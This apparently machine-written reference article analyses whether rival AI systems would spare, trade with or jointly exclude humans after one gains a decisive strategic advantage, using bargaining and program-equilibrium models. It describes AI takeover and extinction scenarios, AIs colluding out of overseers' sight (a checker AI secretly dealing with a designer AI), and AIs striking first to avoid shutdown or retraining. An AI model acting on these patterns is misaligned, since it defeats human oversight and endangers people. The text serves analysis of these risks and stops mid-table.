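# Would Rival AI Systems Trade With or Care About Humans? What It Means for Human Survival After a Decisive Strategic Advantage

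## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and why other AI systems matter to it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else on Earth if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its current meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The holder might be a company or state that controls a very capable AI system, or the AI system itself if its developer has lost control of it. Either way, people without the advantage could no longer protect themselves by force, and their survival would depend on the holder's reasons for keeping them alive, some of which could come from other AI systems.

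A decisive strategic advantage is relative to the strength of rivals, including other AI systems. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could defeat every human army might still lack a decisive advantage if other AIs of similar strength opposed it. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may need to be safe from every present and future attack. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", and tightens it by also requiring effective countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents. Under Bostrom's definition, the holder could be certain to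 win a war and still suffer heavy losses, which the stricter definition rules out.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might use it to create what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A holder could decline to form a singleton, and one could also arise without any decisive lead, for example as a democratic world republic or because all sufficiently advanced agents came to accept the same values. Several AIs that settled on one plan and enforced it together would also fit the definition. More loosely, a world is called unipolar if one agent holds effectively all power, and multipolar if several agents each hold a share that the others cannot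 ignore.

Most people who think a decisive lead is likely expect it to come from AI systems that do AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues set out the reasoning in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026). Once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best systems improves them fastest, so even a small lead widens. The developer then uses its systems to develop military capabilities, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or defences that stop its nuclear missiles. Eventually it can neutralise every opponent with little loss to itself. But the political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

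### Who holds the power

In the first case, a developer holds the advantage and its AI obeys. Amadori and colleagues call the expectation of this outcome the dominance doctrine. Humans would still rule, though perhaps very few of them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which presents this outcome and AI takeover as the two sides of a dilemma, warns that human control of such a system would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. The rulers might not even be the government that won the race, since an engineer could seize the state through a backdoor hidden in the system. Human extinction seems less likely here than in the other cases, because the holder is human and presumably wants at least some people alive. Those in danger would be the holder's enemies and people it has no use for. Rival AIs would belong to other companies and states, and some who hope for this outcome expect the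 winner to bargain with those owners. The 2025 preprint of the doctrines paper quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that America will win decisively.

Now suppose that the developer has lost control of a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals seriously depart from what its developer intended. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, and that an AI which escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs, possibly several acting together, seize effectively all power. His definition excludes AIs that some other human group controls, and AIs that acquire power by paying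 humans for it under deals they largely keep. A misaligned AI with a decisive strategic advantage can't be presumed to want any humans alive, and most of the dispute about rival AIs concerns this case.

It is also possible that no one gains a decisive strategic advantage. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, describes a world of AI systems with different goals, each with partial power and none able to destroy or control another. Wu compares this to the atomic bomb, which the United States had before the Soviet Union did, but with too small a lead to become dominant. He expects such a balance to last for a significant time, though not necessarily forever. Wu thinks multi-AI competition is probably safer for humans than rule by a single AI, but it might not protect them. In his worst scenario, the AIs keep humans as slaves while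 humans are useful and then do not care whether famine or disease kills them.

### When a holder would spare humans

A rival AI is an advanced AI system other than the holder's, with its own goals or owner. The holder may want to trade with it for knowledge, computing power or cooperation on a large project. Trade among AIs could affect humans indirectly. It might maintain rules of exchange that also benefit them, or it might give the holder better partners and leave humans with nothing the holder wants.

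A rival's values can also affect human survival. If it cares whether humans live and has something the holder wants, it can offer that in exchange for sparing them, or withhold it until the holder agrees. If it has nothing the holder wants, it can only ask. A rival that doesn't care about humans will use whatever bargaining power it has for itself.

An inequality puts these considerations on one scale. It is this reference's own device, and none of the authors discussed here uses it. The holder spares humans if

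**G + V + T + C > R**

where

- G is what the holder gains by trading with humans;
- V is the worth it places on their survival;
- T is what others pay it to spare them, counting any penalty from them that it avoids;
- C is the cost to it of taking by force;
- R is what it gains by taking everything humans use, including the freedom to build without keeping the planet habitable.

All five terms measure value as the holder judges it. The inequality compares two courses of action. A holder that leaves humans alone gets G + V + T, while one that takes everything gets R but loses C in doing so. The holder prefers to leave humans alone if G + V + T is greater than R − C, and adding C to both sides gives the inequality above. V can be negative if the AI actively wants humans dead. Greenblatt considers this unlikely but not negligible, because humans are so prominent in AI training data.

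C has two parts: the resources used in the fight, and the chance of losing it multiplied by the harm a loss would do. For most of history, the second part has done a lot to keep the peace. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that deals between humans tend to work when no party can be sure to win a conflict, and that an AI bent on preserving itself might make a deal with humans and keep it only until it was capable of a takeover. With a decisive strategic advantage, at least in the strict sense, the holder has no chance of losing because it can counter every move, and it needs almost no resources to disable its opponents. C therefore drops out, leaving G + V + T > R.

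Suppose, using invented figures, that R is 10, G is 1, V is 2, T is 3 and C is 8. The left side is then 14, so the holder leaves humans alone, mostly because it would lose a lot by attacking them. A decisive advantage reduces C to 0 and the left side to 6, so the holder takes everything, even though its values haven't changed. To reverse that, someone would have to raise T from 3 to more than 7, or the holder would have to care a good deal more than it does.

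Rival AIs could protect humans by fighting for them only while no one had a decisive advantage, because a rival willing to fight raises C. The holder of such an advantage can dominate the rivals too, and can seize what they own as easily as what humans own. A payment then counts towards T only if the holder could not have taken it. Physical goods do badly on this test, while willing work, knowledge that its owner could destroy before capture, and wealth beyond the holder's reach do better.

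The same test applies to G, and one economist's model depends on it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that is stronger than humans and chooses whether to trade with them or steal from them. Unrestrained theft makes humans flee, which reduces the AI's future income, so it has a reason to take only some of what they make. Humans can also threaten to produce no more than they need for subsistence. That makes theft unprofitable, and a patient AI then pays in advance for goods that it would otherwise steal. The AI can easily use force in this model, but it still gains from restraint because it wants output that humans have yet to produce. The claim that catastrophe is "not a foregone conclusion" therefore depends on the AI continuing to want that output. If machines can make the same things for less, or if the AI mainly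 wants the land and energy that humans use, the threat to stop work loses its force and G shrinks towards zero.

### An AI with all the power and no concern

Most parties to the debate agree that an AI would end human life if it held all power, had no concern for humans and faced no outside incentive to spare them. Greenblatt, who thinks literal extinction is unlikely overall, fully accepts this. Concern for humans here means an AI's own preference, however weak, that existing humans stay alive or fare well.

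*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known short statement of the argument. Living things contain energy, and more energy would help an AI reach almost any goal better or faster. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. He argues that an indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere even though the rest of the universe holds vastly more energy, because it could mine asteroids as well. This holds as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. The AI could also kill humans without touching them, by surrounding the sun with collectors to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth.

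Soares's second reason, safety, is that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. His claim about watching humans is weaker than his claim that they could build a rival. One commenter on the essay replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping that human fed, since the guards would just be more copies of machines the AI already has everywhere.

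On trade, Soares compares humans with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived and which survive largely because some people like them. He argues that an AI able to rearrange a human's matter into a better trading partner would do so, and that humans are unlikely to be the best trading partners their matter could make. His argument amounts to setting G to zero in the inequality for a sufficiently capable AI, so only V could save anyone.

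Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that he considers the energy in the biosphere negligible and industrial expansion a more plausible cause of human death. AIs would build power stations, factories and computers as fast as they could, and the by-products would wreck the climate humans depend on. Greenblatt also names industrial expansion as the most likely cause if AIs are totally indifferent to humans, with boiling oceans as one way it could happen. In this account, AIs could kill people without being hostile, because keeping the planet habitable would slow their work and they would have no reason to accept any delay.

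Christiano's main complaint is that avoiding all this would take a tiny share of the AI's resources, so even a faint preference about humans would outweigh what the AI gained by killing them. He is right that this changes the argument, but the AI that Soares describes would still kill everyone, because with G, V, T and C all at zero, any R above zero is enough reason to do so. Soares says that his argument covers only utter indifference and that the case for expecting indifference is a separate one. He holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. Greenblatt thinks it more likely than not that AIs would have some small motive to keep humans alive, either from their own preferences or because someone else pays them.

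## The view that several AIs would settle with each other and leave humans out

If a single all-powerful AI that didn't care about humans would kill them, one obvious remedy is to have several AIs of similar strength, so that none can do as it likes. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes long-term technologies, defends this idea in its book *Gaming the Future*. According to *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the book, the institute expects a variety of AIs to reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several will end up with power, also suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity.

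Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks having several AIs would hardly help humans. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the twenty cooperate with each other and not with humans. They could do this without liking each other, as long as each got more from a deal than from a fight and humans could not join the deal or upset it.

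### Why rivals would rather settle

As an invented example, suppose two equally strong AIs want the same 100 units of resources, including everything humans own, and a war would destroy 20 of those units. Each AI has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each expects 40 on average from fighting. An even split would give each of them 50. Both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 to fighting, and these splits form their bargaining range, which runs from 40 to 60 units for each AI.

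If humans cannot change who would win or how much the war would destroy, neither AI gains anything by giving them a share, and every unit they got would come out of an AI's 50. The same holds for a larger group. With twenty equal AIs, each has a one-in-twenty chance of winning the 80 units, which is worth 4 on average, while an equal split gives it 5, so peace still makes each AI a quarter better off and humans still get nothing.

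Humans would get something if they could do damage. For example, if they could destroy 6 of the 100 units before losing them, the AIs would be better off giving them up to 6 units to prevent this. Being able to help one AI beat another would also give humans something to trade, though people disagree about whether any AI would accept the offer.

In the inequality G + V + T + C > R, T is zero here because the rivals don't care whether humans live and so would give up nothing to save them. The settlement also lowers C. While the AIs were at odds, one might have resisted another's seizure of the planet for its own reasons, and humans might have benefited by accident. Once the AIs have settled, C includes only the losses that humans alone can inflict on an AI that takes what they have.

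But an even split is worth 50 only if both AIs keep to it, and one that secretly rearmed could later seize the rest. Human states face this problem whenever they negotiate. They often can't make a credible commitment, a promise the other side can expect them to keep even when they would gain by breaking it. The case for settlement therefore depends heavily on the claim that AIs could bind themselves in ways humans can't.

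### Reading each other's code

The theory behind that claim predates most of the debate about AI risk. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004, while *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee. The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so players who care only about themselves both defect and get 1 each.

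Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program, and that each program reads the other before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The oldest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single round, even without a court to enforce the deal or later rounds in which to punish cheating.

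Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure for itself whatever the others did. If war is the worst that two AIs can do to each other, this covers every split in their bargaining range. Humans could secure nothing for themselves against superintelligences able to take everything, so the result covers outcomes that leave humans with nothing as well as outcomes that leave them half the planet. The theorem shows that AIs could sustain a deal that excludes humans, but it gives no reason to think they would choose that deal over a more generous one.

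Critch points out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against one that differed only by an irrelevant comment in the code. Rival AIs from different companies would differ by far more than that. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids this problem with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate.

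Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. That satisfies the theorem's condition, so the proof exists and both cooperate. Critch extended the method to programs with limited computing time.

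Even a very capable AI may be unable to prove how a huge neural network will behave. A cruder method is to run the other program and see what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other endlessly.

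*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that simulation works even on programs that are hard to interpret, but has problems in larger groups. With two players, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε steps on average. With three, each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones, which is more than one whenever ε is below a half, so the simulations multiply. For Yudkowsky's twenty AIs, the figure would be 19(1 − ε). More rivals would make a settlement harder in this respect, at least for AIs that had to rely on the simplest kind of simulation.

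Being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee that AIs will agree either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium of the ordinary game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs, because each can submit one that ignores its opponent. For example, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. There is little evidence from AI systems that learn. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identifies only one published study of machine learning in this setting, by Hutter in 2020. In that study, two learning methods designed to influence how an opponent learns converged on mutual cooperation.

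### A joint successor

Reading an AI's code doesn't help if the AI is secretly running something else. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, Wei Dai (2008) suggested a way around this problem. He compared AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of those costs, but the larger company has more trouble with managers and staff who don't fully share its aims.

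AIs could also avoid that trouble by building a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of their own, then handing over all their information and property to it. Each would have to check only the new AI as they built it, which Dai thought much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Humans would then face a single dominant AI, and the earlier rivalry would only have delayed this.

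For two AIs, the successor's goal could be

**U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂**

where U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome meets each founder's goals, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects their bargaining power. The founders would need some care over the formula. Suppose that one wants paperclips and the other staples, that w is a half, and that a unit of metal makes either 10 paperclips or 11 staples. The successor scores 5 for each unit it turns into paperclips and 5.5 for each unit it turns into staples, so it makes no paperclips at all. A founder that foresaw this would insist on a guaranteed share of the metal instead, which is a more complicated contract but hardly one beyond a superintelligence.

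Yudkowsky uses staples and paperclips again to argue against a safety plan in which humans have one AI check another's designs for very small machines. In his example, the designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The two could make a deal, and their human overseers would not see the offer or the acceptance. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let its designs through, and a checker able to verify the commitment could rely on it. Alternatively, the designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence inside a design, written so that a clever enough checker could see it would divide the universe between them.

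Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) that humans couldn't join such a treaty just by asking. They would have to state their values precisely enough to build them into the successor, and then check that it had them. People who could do that would have solved the alignment problem, and would have built an AI with their own values rather than relying on rivals to restrain each other. An AI that had found the solution could share it, but by assumption none of the AIs cares about humans, and an extra signatory would mean smaller shares for the rest. If humans tried to force the solution out of one of them, it could give them a false one that they couldn't detect.

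In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai also concluded that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans can't count on such laws to protect them. Dai added that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals would be a poor partner for one that doesn't, because the merged AI could not both accept and refuse human control. These safety measures might therefore leave the safest AIs out of the merger and weaker than the AIs that merge.

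Humans do have some ways to bind themselves. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* counts among them sellers' pledges to match a competitor's price and also legal contracts, since each party's promise depends on the other's. But contracts usually work because a court can enforce them, and no human court could enforce one against AIs that had jointly taken over.

The merger argument is much more convincing for superintelligences than for AIs a little more capable than people. Ruthenis assumes that each AI could work out a formal statement of its own values, because a problem humans could solve in principle should be easier for a far more capable mind. An AI nearer the human level might understand its own network no better than its developers do. Today's systems can't merge in Dai's sense, and if the ability to coordinate grows gradually, rival AIs could for a time be dangerous but unable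 to make binding agreements. They would also have to agree on one of the many splits that all of them would accept, and Torges (2021) warns in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a failure to agree could itself be catastrophic.

The view that humans would be left out also assumes that every founder is indifferent to them. If U₁ included some concern for human survival, U would include it too, with weight w. Whether that concern changed what the successor did would depend on how many resources the successor would need to satisfy it, as the paperclip example shows.

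### Common sense and colonial history

Ruthenis thinks these mechanisms are plausible but unnecessary. He also describes a version in which the AIs never communicate. He argues that good reasoners tend towards the same methods, so superintelligences would think more alike than humans do. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and one that decided to conspire and share the proceeds honestly could expect the rest to decide the same. This would be acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other does. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't reproduce the AIs' reasoning and the AIs couldn't predict theirs. However, similar methods may not lead to similar choices. Two AIs with different goals and unequal strength are not in the same situation, so good reasoning might lead one to keep a deal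 and the other to break it.

Ruthenis's common-sense version of the argument assumes only that AIs can negotiate with each other faster than with humans. He imagines a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations both want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable and the tribe asks for little. But the two nations' representatives meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. The nation with the offer uses it as a bargaining chip in other disputes, its rival learns of it and makes a better one, and the two reach a deal that harms the tribe. They need no loyalty to each other to do this. They get through many rounds of negotiation in the time the tribe takes over one, so the final terms suit them.

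Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had earlier compared AIs to real colonial powers, and he repeats the comparison in the discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*. He points out that European states fought each other constantly yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected the laws that Europeans kept among themselves to protect his own people would, Kokotajlo says, have been "disastrously wrong". He expects AIs to leave humans out in the same way, even if they are competing furiously or at war with each other. His claim requires less agreement than Dai's, since the AIs need to agree only about humans.

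Kokotajlo gives several reasons for thinking that AIs would coordinate better than people do. Humans are probably nowhere near the limit of how well agents can coordinate, and they seem to have got better at it over history. AIs could use methods that humans can't, such as reading source code. Even without those, he thinks a group of slightly superhuman conspirators would probably coordinate well enough, since ordinary humans have managed coups. Adele Lopez, in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and would be intelligent enough to overcome the obstacles to it.

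The economist Robin Hanson finds it quite implausible that all AIs would naturally merge to defeat the checks that competition provides. In the discussion of his essay, a sceptic attacked another of Kokotajlo's comparisons, which likened AIs to humans who ganged up on horses. The sceptic pointed out that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. AIs will start out inside human institutions, with human owners, and the sceptic doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans.

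Kokotajlo replied with an invented history. European explorers reach the island of Atlantis in 1500. Its cliffs make an invasion impossible, so the explorers trade peacefully, and the Atlanteans bring in European servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs on their own terms. Atlantean law forbids the natives to learn a foreign language or understand how European technology works, which represents humans being unable to keep up with AI. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the natives a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks it very unlikely that the Atlanteans would still be in charge. The story shows that a gradual and voluntary start is weak protection. It is less useful on the point the sceptic disputed, whether the newcomers would act as one side, because it treats "the Europeans" as a single group throughout.

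Colonial history is also more mixed than the comparison suggests. Siam lost territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer state to a shared border. Cortés relied on local allies for most of the army that defeated the Aztecs, so rival groups did deal with people weaker than themselves, although those allies later came under Spanish rule too. Much of the damage in the Americas came from epidemics rather than European coordination. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) says that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI. But the cases do show that powerful groups can hate each other and still jointly exploit a weaker one, so rivalry among the strong does not automatically protect the weak.

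### Many wrong goals instead of one

Another argument that the number of AIs makes little difference concerns what they would do with the world once they had it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument, which he calls "multipolar value fragility", without committing to it. Value fragility is the claim that if two agents have even slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other. In the multipolar version, many agents hold power, you have none, and each agent's values differ at least slightly from yours. The claim is that this future would still be nearly worthless to you, however many agents shared it.

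In the usual illustration, a single AI fills the universe with paperclips. If a hundred AIs divide the universe instead, one might fill its portion with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. Someone who cares about people, friendship or music gains nothing from this variety. More AIs might improve the odds that one of them shares your values, but Carlsmith replies that if the claim about fragility is true, that AI would need exactly the right values, which remains unlikely even with many attempts.

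*AGI Ruin* reaches the same conclusion by treating the group as one agent. It claims that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". The argument is that agents with conflicting goals gain by merging them, and will do so if they can make credible commitments, so we can model them as a single optimiser with a mixed goal. Carlsmith grants that simple models have this result, but he wants separate evidence that a real group of AIs would behave this way. He also doesn't think it obvious that the AIs would divide the universe and each optimise its own portion as hard as possible. He takes seriously the common intuition that agents living alongside each other, with constant friction between them, produce something healthier than a merger or a partition. But he asks for someone to spell it out, because he cannot see why the friction should produce a future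 that an outsider would value.

The claim is also persuasive partly because it uses paperclips as the example. Paperclips are very far from anything humans value, whereas an AI trained to be helpful and honest might end up with only a slightly distorted idea of helpfulness. Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear how strongly such an AI would have to optimize for its values before the resulting future became worthless to people. A future could also lose almost all its potential value without everyone dying. If the AIs filled the galaxies with paperclips but left one inhabited planet alone, everyone on that planet could still be alive.

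Carlsmith also gives a reason to think that an AI would be less inclined to join a takeover that needs many partners, since it could expect only a small share of what they seize. In the earlier example, each of twenty equal partners gets 5 units out of 100. If an AI could already get 3 units' worth of what it wants by working peacefully for humans, it would gain only 2 more from the takeover, compared with 97 if it could take everything alone. A modest risk of failure and punishment, or a mild dislike of violence, could outweigh a gain of 2. This helps humans only while they can still offer the AIs something or make a takeover risky, and a group of AIs that together already held all the power would not face that risk.

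## The view that AIs would trade with humans under a shared system of law

People who expect AIs to trade with humans think humans would have bargaining power when rival AIs settle with each other. Humans would get nothing from that settlement if they could neither help nor hurt any of the parties, but they start out owning almost everything and can do useful work, and AIs may come to need the same laws that protect human owners. Most of these writers don't count on AIs caring about humans. People already live safely among strangers who don't care about them, and they might live among AIs in the same way.

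The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place with demand for their skills, good products at cheap prices, and little theft or violence, rather than check how its inhabitants had answered a survey about values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots in the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Later, when humans have few skills left to sell, they will be more like retirees choosing a country, who mainly need neighbours who respect property. Hanson expects the robot economy to be so rich that humans' retirement income would buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in it.

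Hanson says this requires the robots to keep the peace with humans under the same law that they use among themselves. An AI that robbed humans would then be weakening a rule that protected its own property. He returns to the idea in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, arguing that strangers need to resemble us only enough to use our methods of keeping peace, such as contracts and treaties. One commenter on the 2009 essay objected that fair markets have appeared only where people stopped elites from cheating, which "won't happen under a singleton". Hanson's condition also may not hold if Wei Dai's argument about mergers is right, since AIs that can merge may not need property law among themselves at all.

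Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that most AIs would do better by compromising and staying within the law than by attempting a takeover. An AI might do what a person wants because it shares the person's values or because the person pays it. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips, and a more capable AI would earn more. A takeover might fail, and its planners would have to recruit allies, any of whom might expose the plot. Fighting would also destroy things that the AI could otherwise have bought. In Barnett's account, humans would live on their capital and on government benefits.

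He thinks this holds even for extremely powerful AIs, whose high wages would let them get what they want without violence. He thinks the case is even stronger if no small group of AIs could take over the world. But the risks of a failed or exposed takeover shrink as an AI's lead grows. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would risk little by attacking and would need few allies, so it would lose most of these reasons to compromise.

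### When a deal beats a war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines this dependence on power using the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain why states fight even though fighting is wasteful. The earlier example of two equally strong AIs was a simple case of this model, which also covers unequal opponents.

Suppose that an AI and humanity are in dispute over a pot of 100. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would cost each side 10. The AI expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and humans expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Any split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is better for both of them than war. More generally, if the AI wins with probability p, and war costs the AI a and humans h, the bargaining range consists of every AI share x for which

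**100p − a ≤ x ≤ 100p + h**

with x no higher than 100. Unless x reaches that ceiling, the range is as wide as the two costs added together, so a more expensive war leaves more room for peace. Goldstein has war destroy a fixed proportion of the pot instead of costing each side a fixed amount, but the reasoning is the same.

Now let the AI grow stronger, so that it becomes more likely to win and loses less by fighting:

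| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Least the AI will accept | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, so it has no reason to accept less than everything, however much humans would lose in the war. Goldstein leaves such AIs out of his analysis. He says that models of this kind don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the cost of conflict to the stronger side shrinks as the gap in power widens.

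Even rough equals may fail to reach a good bargain because they disagree about who would win a war. If the AI puts its own chance at 0.7 while humans put it at 0.3, each side expects 60 from war, but no split of 100 gives both of them 60. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because nobody has fought a war like this before and developers can't read an AI's plans from its network. He also expects many humans to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so to see no need to bargain with them.

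Expected shifts in power are a harder problem, because they can cause a war even if both sides know exactly how strong the other is. Suppose the two sides have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year keeps both. The AI has a 0.3 chance of winning now but will have a 0.9 chance next year, and each side loses 10 by fighting in either year. Humans who attack now expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year. Next year the AI will expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will leave them at most 20. Waiting is therefore worth at most 120 to humans, so they do better to attack.

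This leaves both sides worse off. The AI expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from a war now, so it would accept 60 over the two years. It could offer humans all of this year's pot and 40 of next year's, which would give them 140. But next year the AI could expect 80 by fighting, more than the 60 it would get by keeping the deal. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe the offer.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large shifts of this kind: AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they increasingly help to build their successors. He cites work by James Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can still reach a bargain during a gradual shift, which makes sudden jumps the most dangerous. One of his examples of a state attacking before a rival could become stronger is Israel's 1981 bombing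 of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

Some bargains would shift power between humans and AIs. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and it could not be sure how humans would use the switch. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it would be in a stronger position to demand further improvements. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whichever side gets the territory can use it to win the next dispute. He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would make these shifts smaller without requiring either side to trust the other's promises about them.

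### Small contracts in place of one large promise

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way round the problem of promises in private law. Peter Salib is a law professor, and his co-author is the same Simon Goldstein. They start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals can delete or retrain it, and the state will back the company if the AI resists. An AI that expects this has a motive to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it:

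| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think that giving an AI a right not to be deleted would be too fragile a way to keep it from rebelling. In their model, humans get 5,000 by exploiting a peaceful AI, and the right transfers 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI then prefers obeying, which gets it 1,500, to rebelling, which gets it 1,000. But if attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would still need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep granting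 a right that only cost them money.

Contracts are different because both parties gain from them. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a simple sale, in which a court makes anyone who breaks the deal pay for it:

| | Without an enforceable contract | With an enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the deal** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **One keeps it, the other cheats** | 0 for the honest party, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
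| **Neither keeps it** | 1 each | 1 each |

Without the court, neither party bothers to deal because each would do better by cheating, but the court makes keeping their word the better choice for both. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as companies do. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be useless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract under which an AI designed a vaccine in return for computing time, and there could be billions of contracts like that.

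Each sale is worth only 3, which looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack. But sales can continue, while an attack ends them for good. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade. The choice then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
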